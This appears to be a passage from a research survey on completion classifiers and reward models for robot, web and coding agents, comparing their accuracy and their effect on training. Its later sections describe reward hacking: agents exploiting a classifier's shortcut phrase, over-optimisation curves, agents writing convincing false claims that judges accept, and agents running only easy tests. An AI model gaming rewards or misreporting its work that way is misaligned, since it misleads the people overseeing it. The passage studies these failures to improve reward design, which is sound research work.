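A model pretrained on large amounts of text and images may already connect a word like "flower" with what a flower looks like. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps a completion classifier. They gave Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, a video clip of eight frames, one second apart, and a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They fine-tuned the layers that process images and left the language layers unchanged.

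People labelled the recordings by watching them and marking the moment the task succeeded. If they disagreed about whether it had succeeded, the majority decided. Clips that ended in a successful state became positive examples, and all other clips became negative examples.

Du and colleagues measured the classifier's own accuracy and compared it with models that other researchers had designed for each setting. For the simulated house and the robot, they used balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of failures correctly rejected. In terms of Youden's index J,

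balanced accuracy = (1 + J) / 2.

A classifier that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%.

The training data contained about 547,000 recordings of people and agents in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. People made up the tasks for each other, so the same request occurred in many wordings. The task-specific model received the instruction and 32 frames from the whole episode.

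| Test set | Task-specific model | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Flamingo's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| New episodes of training tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% | 0.67 |
| Training tasks attempted by new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| New tasks attempted by new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% | 0.19 |

Human raters scored about 88%, because they sometimes disagreed with each other. Both models came close to that on the training tasks. These test sets included reworded instructions, so rewording probably lowers scores only slightly when the training data already contain many phrasings, but Du and colleagues did not report results for the reworded instructions separately. Scores did not fall for new agents, which is encouraging for a classifier that must judge an agent whose behaviour changes during training.

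The new tasks included arranging objects in a square, when the training tasks had used only arcs and triangles, and hitting a candle with a pillow, when no training task had used the word "hit". Others involved unfamiliar objects such as a train engine. On these new tasks, the task-specific model did no better than guessing. Flamingo did somewhat better, with a J of 0.19, but if its errors were random, they would shrink the average reward difference between success and failure to about a fifth of its true size. The study doesn't show whether new objects, new actions or new shapes caused the most errors.

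Flamingo scored 50% without fine-tuning, so pretraining alone was not enough. The comparison between the two fine-tuned models cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because their designs also differed.

**A robot arm.** The robot's six tasks were to insert a small, medium or large gear into a base, or to remove one. People provided about 102,000 demonstrations and labelled each one for all six tasks. The table compares Flamingo, trained on all six tasks together, with a separate image classifier for each task, using balanced accuracy averaged over the tasks.

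| Condition | Task-specific models | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and objects as in training | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Camera at the back instead of the front | 65.7% | 83.8% |

The familiar test set included all the training episodes plus 2,076 new ones. Memorisation of the training episodes may therefore partly explain both the 98.3% and 89.7% figures and the apparent drop in new conditions.

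Flamingo lost less accuracy than the task-specific models, but it was not always more accurate. With extra objects in the scene, the task-specific models were still better at judging whether each gear had been removed. Flamingo had already been weaker on removals, possibly because the training data contained five times as many insertions as removals.

With the back camera, the task-specific model for inserting the large gear fell to 50.9%. This figure doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made, because an episode counted as a success only if the model labelled the start "not completed" and the end "completed". A model that always output "completed" would therefore classify every episode as a failure, as would one that always output "not completed". Both would score 50%, even though the first would reward a robot for every failure and the second would never reward it.

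The hardest test used Ego4D, a dataset of first-person videos of people doing everyday activities such as washing dishes and gardening. Positive clips included the moment an object changed state, and negative clips came from just before the change. Fine-tuned Flamingo reached 99% accuracy on the training clips but only 62% on clips from new videos. Without fine-tuning it reached 50%, or 52% with four examples in the prompt. New videos can differ in people, places, objects and actions, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

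Du and colleagues also ran a small policy experiment with the gears, using each detector to select successful demonstrations and training a robot to imitate them. The robot inserted the large gear in 30 of 100 trials with Flamingo's selection and in only 33 with the task-specific model's, although the task-specific model had been more accurate (99.1% against 95.0%). The robot practised only familiar tasks, so this experiment doesn't show whether a policy could learn a new task from the detector.

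### Robot reward models in 2026

Later reward models start from stronger vision-language models and use more varied data, but the published tests of their completion judgements are less informative than those of Du and colleagues. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 24 sources, including real robots, people's hands and simulators. They made three separate reward models, one to compare two moments in an episode, one to estimate progress from 0 to 1, and one to judge completion.

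None of this required people to label individual frames. Software took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording of a successful or demonstration episode, and each frame's position in the recording indicated how far the task had progressed.

On held-out data, the completion model was 69.38% accurate, compared with 69.23% for Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original model was already good at recognising goals. The labels may also explain the small difference. If the negatives are earlier frames of successful episodes, the model may classify anything that looks like the end of a recording as a success. The paper doesn't report the share of completions in the test data, so a model that gave the same answer every time might have scored as high as 69%.

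Wu and colleagues also tested the models on held-out tasks in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator that was not among the training sources. They compared the models' outputs with the simulator's signals on 80 recordings. The completion model had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 on recordings of the robot's initial policy and 0.80 on recordings made after reinforcement learning. The completion model was the same in both tests, so its score depended considerably on the policy it was judging. The progress model did better, with 0.87 and 0.95. The paper gives no ROC-AUC for familiar tasks, so we can't calculate how much it fell on the new ones.

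Next, they used the rewards to train the policy in the simulator:

| Reward used for training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 55.6% |
| Completion, without fine-tuning | 57.6% |
| Completion, fine-tuned | 57.0% |
| Progress, without fine-tuning | 54.4% |
| Progress, fine-tuned | 58.9% |
| The simulator's true reward | 60.7% |

Each reward was used in only one training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by 2 or 3 points. Training with the true reward raised the success rate by only 5 points, so the test can barely distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one. In the same set-up, training with three other recent reward models gave success rates of 57.4% (Robometer), 53.4% (RoboReward) and 51.1% (TOPReward). The last two are below the initial policy's rate. The comparison also measures the policy's success rather than the accuracy of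 each reward model's outputs.

Fine-tuning mattered more for progress scores on real robots. Wu and colleagues used these scores to decide which of a robot's own attempts it should imitate, then ran 60 trials of each of four tasks. With scores from the fine-tuned model, success rose on all four. With scores from the original Qwen3-VL, success fell from 47% to 18% at opening a drawer and from 43% to 32% at stacking a can on a cube. However, the original model gave the best result for pulling a tissue from a box, where success rose from 8% to 95%, compared with 88% for the fine-tuned model.

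In *WISE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train robots with a reward model that also judges completion. The model's only inputs are two camera views, so it cannot be tested on new instructions. Using the last frame, it correctly classified over 90% of recorded successes and failures. The paper doesn't mention holding out any tasks, so this is best read as a result for familiar ones.

During training, the reward model in WISE scores images generated by a second network, which predicts what the cameras would show after each possible action. These images are an unfamiliar kind of observation, and the paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on them. With completion as the only reward, the robot succeeded in 57.3% of attempts at three simulated tasks, about the same as the 57.8% before training. Combining completion with progress and confidence raised the success rate to 68.3%.

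Zhang and colleagues also tested a real robot with objects at new heights, different lighting, extra objects and reworded instructions. WISE raised average success from 42.5% to 68.8% in these conditions, and from 60.0% to 77.5% in normal conditions. But the robot acted without the reward model in these tests, so they measure only how well the policy generalises.

### Which kinds of novelty cost most

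The next table compares the clearest results for each kind of novelty. Its last column includes the test by Nair and colleagues in which volunteers reworded commands for a simulated robot.

| What was new | Classifier's own accuracy | Success of the agent only |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Little apparent loss, but not measured separately (Du and colleagues) | 56% to 46% (Nair and colleagues) |
| Combination of known words | Good F1 on all four kinds, if "flower" was the exception (Colas and colleagues) | 86% to 74% with reward regression (Fu and colleagues) |
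| Concepts | 85% to 59% with Flamingo, 85% to 50% with the task-specific model (Du and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Extra objects | 90% to 89% with Flamingo, 98% to 88% with task-specific models (Du and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Camera position | 90% to 84% with Flamingo, 98% to 66% with task-specific models (Du and colleagues) | Not measured |
| House | Not measured | 86% to 66% with reward regression (Fu and colleagues) |

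Accuracy fell most on new tasks. Relative to the 50% expected from guessing, Flamingo lost about three-quarters of its advantage on new tasks but only about 15% with a new camera position. The task-specific models lost all of their advantage on new tasks and two-thirds of it with the new camera position. Pretraining therefore helped much more with unfamiliar views than with unfamiliar tasks. Some of the new tasks may have been harder to judge regardless of novelty, and training a classifier on them would show how much of the drop was due to novelty.

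The order may be different for text observations. If the text contains "You carry a kettle", a classifier can judge "pick up the kettle" by matching the noun, even if it has never encountered a kettle. It can't match words this way in an image. A new verb is probably harder than a new noun, because after an agent hits a candle with a pillow, the text may mention both objects without containing the word "hit". The nearest text equivalent of a new camera position is a different wording of the same facts, such as "Inventory: mug" instead of "You carry a mug". A classifier trained on only one template could fail on another, much as the gear classifiers failed with the back camera.

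## How well do they judge agents that use websites, computers and code?

A classifier trained to judge web tasks was about 80% accurate, while prompted language models reached 70–73% on the same recordings. In a larger 2025 test against expert labels, no prompted judge had a precision above 70%, so about three in ten of the runs the best judge approved had failed.

Most other reward models for these agents predict a score or rank attempts instead of judging whether the task was completed. They usually help an agent choose among several attempts, even in environments they weren't trained on. There is much less evidence about how well they work on code.

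### What the classifier has to read

A text game describes a scene in a few sentences, but a web page can contain thousands of words. Developers can give the page to a classifier as HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's headings, buttons and fields). They can also add a log of the agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before each one. The full text of every page would often be too long for a language model to process, so many developers keep only the last page and the list of actions.

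The last page an agent reaches doesn't always show the full result. For example, an agent that ordered a product twice may end on the same confirmation page as one that ordered it once. When the instruction is a question, the result is the agent's reply rather than a page.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in a simulated shop that a prompted GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted as successful. The instruction was to buy the cheapest cereal in the Cereals category with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, Cocoa Puffs, but stopped after putting it in the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

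The instruction contains four conditions, and each requires different evidence:

| Condition | Evidence needed | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| The product is in the Cereals category | The category listing | Met |
| The box shows a character | The product picture | Met |
| No such cereal is cheaper | Prices on an earlier page | Met |
| The agent bought it | An order confirmation | Missing |

The same run would fulfil "add the cheapest cereal with a graphic character to the cart". A classifier must distinguish buying from adding to a cart to judge both instructions correctly. Developers could therefore store the run twice, as a negative example for "buy" and a positive example for "add to the cart". A text-only classifier might also miss the character on the box, because the product description may not mention it.

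### Prompted judges and expert labels

To measure how often judges make such mistakes, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks and had six experts label them. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The researchers tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs. The judges were all prompted language models, with no training on labelled runs.

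The table gives results for seven of the judges and for the rule-based programs that normally score these tasks. The first five judges received the instruction, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the accessibility tree of the last page. AER-C used GPT-4o with a written caption of the last screenshot. NNetNav used Llama 3.3 with a summary of how the pages had changed. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

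| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% | 0.67 |
| AER-C | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% | 0.59 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Rule-based programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 0.52 |

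The rules rank best by precision, which Lù and colleagues prefer because a false positive adds a failed run to the training data, but worst by J, because they miss almost half of the successes. One question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rules rejected the answer because they required those three words alone.

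Such rejections can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rate under the rules was 29.5% for an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL and 25.6% for one based on GPT-4o. Under the experts' judgments, it was 33.3% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent and 42.3% for the GPT-4o agent.

Results also varied across the five sets of tasks. The next table compares the GPT-4o judge with the rules. The share of successes and the false-positive rate are again calculated from the published figures.

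| Tasks | Successful runs | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o false-positive rate | Rules: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (simulated shop, forum, map and others) | 38% | 70.2% | 89.1% | 24% | 79.0% / 53.8% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 29% | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20% | 85.2% / 58.2% |
| AssistantBench (live websites) | 7% | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2% | 25.0% / 12.5% |
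| WorkArena (business software, simple tasks) | 58% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7% | 100% / 91.9% |
| WorkArena++ (business software, harder tasks) | 15% | 63.0% | 55.8% | 6% | 83.3% / 38.5% |

GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena but 63.0% on the harder WorkArena++, because successes made up a much smaller share of the runs there. It wrongly accepted failures at similar rates on both, 2 of 27 on WorkArena and 17 of 296 on WorkArena++. Its recall was worse on WorkArena++, where it missed nearly half of the successful runs. AssistantBench had only eight successes, so its precision and recall figures are rough.

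The judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9% when it received only the agent's actions and reasoning. Adding the last screenshot raised these to 64.5% and 78.3%. Adding the accessibility tree instead gave 61.5% and 86.1%, so the page itself hardly helped the judge reject failures. Adding both was no better than adding the screenshot alone.

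Several mistakes that Lù and colleagues examined fit this explanation. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column but opened the second product in the first row. It wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. Another agent wrote that it had applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated this. An agent trained on such verdicts might learn to write more convincing reasoning.

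Newer judges can be stricter without being clearly better. The large prompted judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were more precise than the older ones but missed far more successes. Sun and colleagues' 2026 results on hard cases also give little reason to think a stronger model solves the problem.

Developers nevertheless use prompted judges as rewards. *Weblica* (2026) trained web agents using a GPT-4o judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge received the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. A judge can agree with people this often and still have a precision of only 70%. In Lù and colleagues' test, the GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts on about 86% of runs, mostly because it correctly rejected many failures.

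How much precision matters depends on how the software uses a verdict. *WebGym* (2026) gives each run a reward of 1 or 0 and trains the agent to imitate only the runs that earned 1. As in TEDUO, a false positive does more harm than a missed success, because the agent would learn to imitate a failed run. This training raised success on the test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

### A trained classifier for web tasks

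In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a completion classifier that takes an instruction and a text observation and outputs whether the agent has completed the instruction. A single model judges every instruction, unlike TEDUO's networks.

The training tasks came from WebArena-Lite, a human-checked subset of WebArena in which a program scores each task. Qi and colleagues reworded the tasks, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the scoring programs to match. Several agents attempted the tasks, and the programs labelled the attempts.

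The classifier is a language model with 8 billion parameters that takes as input the instruction, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page. The reward is 1 if the model assigns "YES" a higher probability than "NO" as the next word.

The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of three prompted judges. "GPT-4" received the same input as the classifier, while the other two received the final page as a caption or a screenshot.

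| Test data | Trained classifier | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with captions | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite test tasks | 80.8% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| About 100 runs labelled by hand | 79.4% | 71.2% | 73.3% | 70.5% |

With the same input, the much smaller trained model was 8 to 9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4. The hand-labelled sample is small, though, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes were mainly false positives or false negatives.

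Some of the training labels may also be wrong. Lù and colleagues found that WebArena's rules miss almost half of the successes, so a classifier trained on their labels could learn to reject correct answers with unexpected wording. The human checks on WebArena-Lite may have removed some of these errors. The classifier's accuracy was also nearly the same on the runs that people had labelled, which suggests that faulty rules did not distort it much.

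Qi and colleagues needed a classifier because their training process kept generating new instructions, and no program existed to score them. After each phase, a language model wrote variations on the instructions that the agent had failed. A second network estimated the agent's chance of success on each one, and the software kept those with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75. People then removed instructions that were clearly impossible. The new instructions were for familiar websites, so this is an easier test for the classifier than a new site would be.

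Reinforcement learning started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows the agent's success on WebArena-Lite's test tasks.

| Site | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (Reddit) | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Software development (GitLab) | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| Shop administration | 20.0% | 54.3% |
| Map | 33.3% | 36.7% |
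| Online shop | 17.8% | 31.1% |
| All tasks | 20.6% | 42.4% |

Qi and colleagues' main result is a rise from 4.8% before any training to 42.4%. Demonstrations account for 16 points of that rise. The same reinforcement learning improved a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 23.0% to 49.1%.

An accuracy of 80% was therefore enough to double the agent's success. If the classifier misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, J was about 0.6. An agent can learn from a classifier with that J if the errors are random.

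The method also stores runs that the classifier judged successful and reuses some of them in later phases, so a false positive can influence the agent more than once. But when Qi and colleagues removed the store, the agent's performance declined over time because it forgot earlier skills.

The gain isn't all due to the classifier. DigiRL, an earlier method that trains agents on a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3% from the same starting point, and Qi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their new instructions. Training the same agent with GPT-4's verdicts would show how much the extra 8 points of accuracy help.

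### Predicting how a run will end

A completion verdict on the last page gives no information about which earlier steps were good. *AgentRM* trains a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict, from any point in a run, how well the run will end. The training data came from the shop WebShop, the household simulation ALFWorld and the science simulation ScienceWorld. The researchers produced it as follows:

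1. They trained an agent on a quarter of the available expert demonstrations.
2. The agent explored the remaining instructions. For each one, software arranged its attempts as a tree, in which the branches from a state are the different actions the agent tried there.
3. In each of 40 rounds, the software chose a promising state, sampled up to five next actions, and let the agent continue from each result to the end. The environment's own program scored the outcome.
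4. The average score of the attempts that passed through a state became its label. The researchers discarded states with fewer than three visits.

To choose a state in step 3, the software starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

V(s) + 0.5 √[log N(parent) / (1 + N(s))].

V is a state's average score so far and N is its number of visits. The second term favours states that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose a state averages 0.4 after three visits, and two new continuations score 1 and 0. Its new average is (3 × 0.4 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.44.

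The reward model learns to predict these averages by minimising the squared error. An output of 0.44 is the expected score if this particular agent continues, not the probability that the instruction has been completed. Like other labels that predict the future, this score can go out of date as the agent improves.

The agent made five attempts at each task, and the software kept the one with the highest score predicted by the reward model, which was not used to train the agent. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent in six environments that the reward model had not been trained on. Most of the scores measure partial progress, with 100 as the maximum. The prompted judge was an untrained model of the same size.

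| Held-out environment | Single attempt | Best of five, prompted judge | Best of five, AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Text adventures (Jericho) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| Planning puzzles (PDDL) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Looking up facts with software tools | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Editing to-do lists and spreadsheets | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

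The simple average rises from about 47 to 57 with the reward model and to 50 with the prompted judge. The published gain of 8.8 points also includes the three training environments. The reward model helps most in the maze and in BabyAI, which resembles two of the training environments. It makes little difference to the editing tasks, which of the six are most like ordinary office work.

The reward model also helped agents whose runs it had not been trained on. The average score of a Llama 3 agent with 70 billion parameters rose from 62.4 to 74.9 over all nine environments, and the averages of four other agents rose too. But in one environment, where agents used tools to look up facts, the score of a Qwen2.5 agent with 14 billion parameters fell from 80.0 to 48.3. Either the reward model picked poor attempts, or most of the five attempts it chose from were worse than the agent's usual one.

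The reward model receives the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, except the observation after the last action. Adding that observation raised the overall average only from 61.5 to 62.0. Removing every observation lowered it to 61.2, and removing the reasoning as well lowered it to 58.3. The model therefore works largely by recognising good sequences of actions.

This may be enough to choose between attempts, but relying on it to judge completion is risky. In the cereal example, the actions would reveal the mistake because the agent never clicked a button to buy. If the agent had clicked it and the shop had rejected the payment, the actions would look right and only the page would show the failure.

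### Ranking good and bad attempts

AgentRM depends on programs that score each run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, remove that requirement by building the good and bad attempts themselves:

1. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reads an observation and proposes an instruction.
2. An agent attempts it.
3. The language model reads the attempt and rewrites the instruction to match what the agent actually did. This is hindsight relabelling.
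4. The software changes some of the actions to produce a second attempt that no longer fulfils the rewritten instruction.

One WebShop instruction asks for two 4-ohm, 6-watt speaker units for less than $50. In the good attempt, the agent selects a matching product and clicks "buy now", while in the bad one it selects a different product. The method produced 2,436 such pairs for WebShop and 4,064 for ScienceWorld without human labels. A pair is wrong if the rewritten instruction misdescribes the good attempt, or if the altered actions in the bad attempt still fulfil the instruction.

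The reward model R, which has about 3 billion parameters, reads the instruction x and a whole attempt h, including screenshots where they exist. Training minimises

−log σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)),

where h⁺ is the good attempt, h⁻ is the bad one, and σ is the logistic function. This has the same form as Christiano and colleagues' preference model, so a high score does not mean that the agent has completed the instruction.

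Chen and colleagues also trained the model on the same attempts with ordinary completion labels, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The table compares the two versions on ScienceWorld's unseen tasks. Each agent made up to ten attempts, and the model chose one.

| Agent | Single attempt | Chosen by ranking model | Chosen by completion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 55.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 8B | 23.8 | 28.1 | 22.2 |
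| Mistral 7B | 19.6 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Phi 3.8B | 6.5 | 17.0 | 13.7 |

The ranking model helped every agent, but the gains were small except for Phi's. Gains were larger in WebShop, where the 70-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 50.4 to 62.0, and to 66.8 when the reward model guided a tree search. The unseen tasks took place in a simulator that had supplied training data, so they differed less from the training tasks than AgentRM's new environments did.

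Reward models trained on completion labels did worse than those trained on ranked pairs in all 16 comparisons, which covered seen and unseen tasks and two ways of using the scores. For three of the four agents in the table, using the classifier to choose among several attempts gave worse results than making a single attempt.

This is a disadvantage of completion labels only when choosing between attempts. If a classifier scores several attempts at 0.99, it offers little help in finding the best one. ScienceWorld also awards partial credit, so the order of two incomplete attempts affects the result. For a developer who wants to reward completion, the problem is that the ranking model ranks one attempt highest even when all ten have failed, and it has no natural threshold for rejecting them all.

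AgentRM shows a similar pattern. A reward model trained only on the final scores of whole runs reached an overall average of 54.7, compared with 61.5 for the model trained on the averages from the search trees. This comparison is less direct because the two models also calculated rewards differently.

A trained reward model still worked better than a prompted one. The Phi agent scored 20.0 on ScienceWorld's seen tasks with Chen and colleagues' trained model, 16.0 when they replaced it with a prompted Llama judge about 20 times larger, and 9.6 with a single attempt. Removing images from the reward model had a smaller effect, lowering WebShop scores by 0.4 points for the Llama 70B agent and 3.1 points for the Mistral agent.

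Chen and colleagues offer mixed evidence for their claim that their method needs little data. With a fifth of the training pairs, the Llama 8B agent scored 26.8 on the unseen tasks, above the 23.8 for a single attempt, but the Llama 70B agent dropped to 50.0, about 5 points below its single attempt. A strong agent's attempts probably differ in subtler ways, so a weak reward model can easily pick a worse one.

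### Judging one action at a time

In *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called Similar to score individual actions on websites, phones and desktop computers. It scores each action on its helpfulness, the odds that the task will then succeed, efficiency, relevance to the task, and coherence with the previous step. For the training data, software calculated the first three scores by simulating how the task might continue, and GPT-4o judged the other two. A small network then learned how to weight the five scores for each instruction.

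The accompanying benchmark, SRM, tests whether a model can pick the better of two actions. The best version of Similar was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the same model without this training and 39.5% for GPT-4o. Similar clearly beat the other models but did only modestly better than guessing, which should score 50%. The other two scored below 50%, possibly because the benchmark counts ties or unusable answers as errors.

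The scores still helped agents. On tasks that Miao and colleagues had kept out of the training data, choosing actions with Similar raised the OS-Atlas agent's success rate from 30.4% to 35.4% on Android phones and from 14.3% to 17.8% on desktop computers. Training the agent on preference data from Similar raised its success rate on WebArena from 20.2% to 37.3%. These results don't measure whether Similar recognises a completed instruction, because an action can be helpful long before the task is done.

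### Code

Software projects often already have unit tests, small programs that check whether parts of the code behave correctly. These tests can label an agent's attempts as successes or failures. A classifier trained on those labels, usually called a verifier, could judge work that has no tests. It would receive the problem description, the log of the agent's commands and the final code changes.

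The end of such a log can mislead a classifier just as a shop's last page can. It might show that all tests passed when the agent had run only the easy ones. A classifier that received only the last lines could not detect this, because the command that selected the tests would appear earlier in the log.

To test a verifier fairly, developers would have to keep whole repositories (the collections of files that make up software projects) out of its training data. Otherwise the verifier could learn that changes to a certain file usually fail. Zhao kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. This is a weaker test because a new task differs less from the training data than a new repository, where the files, conventions and tests are all unfamiliar.

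None of the reward models above learned from coding runs labelled by unit tests, so their results give little idea of how a verifier would perform on an unseen repository. AgentRM tested its model on competitive programming problems, where choosing the best of five programs raised success from 13.3% to 13.9%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had acquired general reasoning abilities. A more cautious interpretation is that a model trained on shopping, housework and science experiments was almost no help in choosing between programs.

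A verifier would also copy any systematic mistakes in the tests, such as accepting programs that crash on an empty file.

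## What happens when an agent is trained hard against the classifier?

An agent trained against a classifier for long enough may earn more and more reward while completing fewer instructions. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. It has happened with both learned judges and hand-written checks, and it can happen even when the classifier is accurate on stored pairs. Several defences make it rarer or easier to notice, but most of them miss any mistake that the classifier and the validator share.

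### How a phrase becomes a target

A test on stored pairs measures how often the classifier is wrong about observations already collected. An agent trained against the classifier in effect searches for observations that score highly, and it can reach kinds of observation that the stored data doesn't contain.

Suppose a text kitchen prints "The fridge clicks shut" whenever the agent closes the fridge. A developer has 1,000 labelled observations for the instruction "put the mug in the fridge". Agents that complete it usually close the door afterwards, so the phrase appears in most completions and few failures:

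| | Phrase present | Phrase absent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 190 | 10 |
| Not completed | 8 | 792 |

A classifier that responds only to the phrase is 98.2% accurate on these pairs, with a precision of 96% and a recall of 95%. For an agent that starts training in front of the fridge, fetching the mug, putting it inside and closing the door takes 8 steps, while opening and closing the empty fridge takes 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on step 8 is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48 and a reward on step 2 is worth 0.9. The agent therefore gets almost twice the discounted reward by opening and closing the fridge without the mug, and it will probably discover this shorter routine first.

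After training, the agent may open and close the empty fridge in every episode. The classifier's precision on those episodes is then zero, although it is still 98.2% accurate on the stored pairs.

Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that these tests understate how many exploitable false positives a policy will find, but nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. False negative rates can also vary widely with problem difficulty. One verifier in their review rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

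### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers studied this problem systematically in language models before they did so for completion classifiers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, examined preference models, which score a chatbot's answers. Measuring the true reward would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

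The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the original policy's. When the software generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and any further optimisation lowers the true reward. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term over-optimisation for the falling part of the curve, where a higher measured reward means a lower true one.

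Normally distributed noise alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose the measured score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then raises the true reward, on average, by a fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the apparent gain. With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average has a true reward that is, on average, 1 point above average. The true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that another kind of error or noise must have been involved. A systematic error like the fridge phrase would be consistent with the fall.

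Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early.

There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data resist optimisation equally well, but these models all shared one design and one source of labels. Later experiments with more varied judges contradicted this. Had it been true in general, developers could have relied on stored test data to choose a safe reward.

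### Rewards for partial matches in Montezuma's Revenge

In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tested a completion classifier in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys. The agent already received a reward from the game for reaching a goal and a bonus for entering unfamiliar states. The researchers added a reward for following instructions taken from game forums, such as "jump to grab the key".

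The classifier took short video clips and a sentence as input. It learned from 5,000 three-second clips of people playing, with descriptions written by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Software created negative examples by replacing the verbs and nouns in these descriptions, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "kill the ladder". The best version had 67% precision and 80% recall, though figures that match such simple fractions (2/3 and 4/5) suggest a very small test set.

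Huang and colleagues also simulated three instruction rewards using the game's internal state. The first rewarded only exact matches in the right order. The second added a smaller reward for partial matches, and the third also dropped the order requirement. The table shows the share of training runs that reached the goal in each of three rooms and the average learning speed.

| Added instruction reward | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Learning speed |
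|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Trained classifier | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Simulated, exact matches only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.61 |
| Simulated, partial matches too | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Simulated, partial matches in any order | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.05 |

Adding the classifier's reward cut average success from 100% to 16.7%. A possible explanation comes from the simulated rewards. When order didn't matter, agents in room A2 kept trying to follow the last instruction, walking left to the door, without first collecting the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would have earned more reward in total, so the best policy had not changed, but the agents didn't find it in the training time available.

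Other completion classifiers might do less harm. This one was inaccurate, and "success" meant reaching the goal rather than following the instructions. Even the exact reward slowed learning in room A2, where agents without it discovered a jump that the instructions didn't mention. But in room A1, the exact reward roughly doubled the speed of learning.

### False positives in image-based rewards

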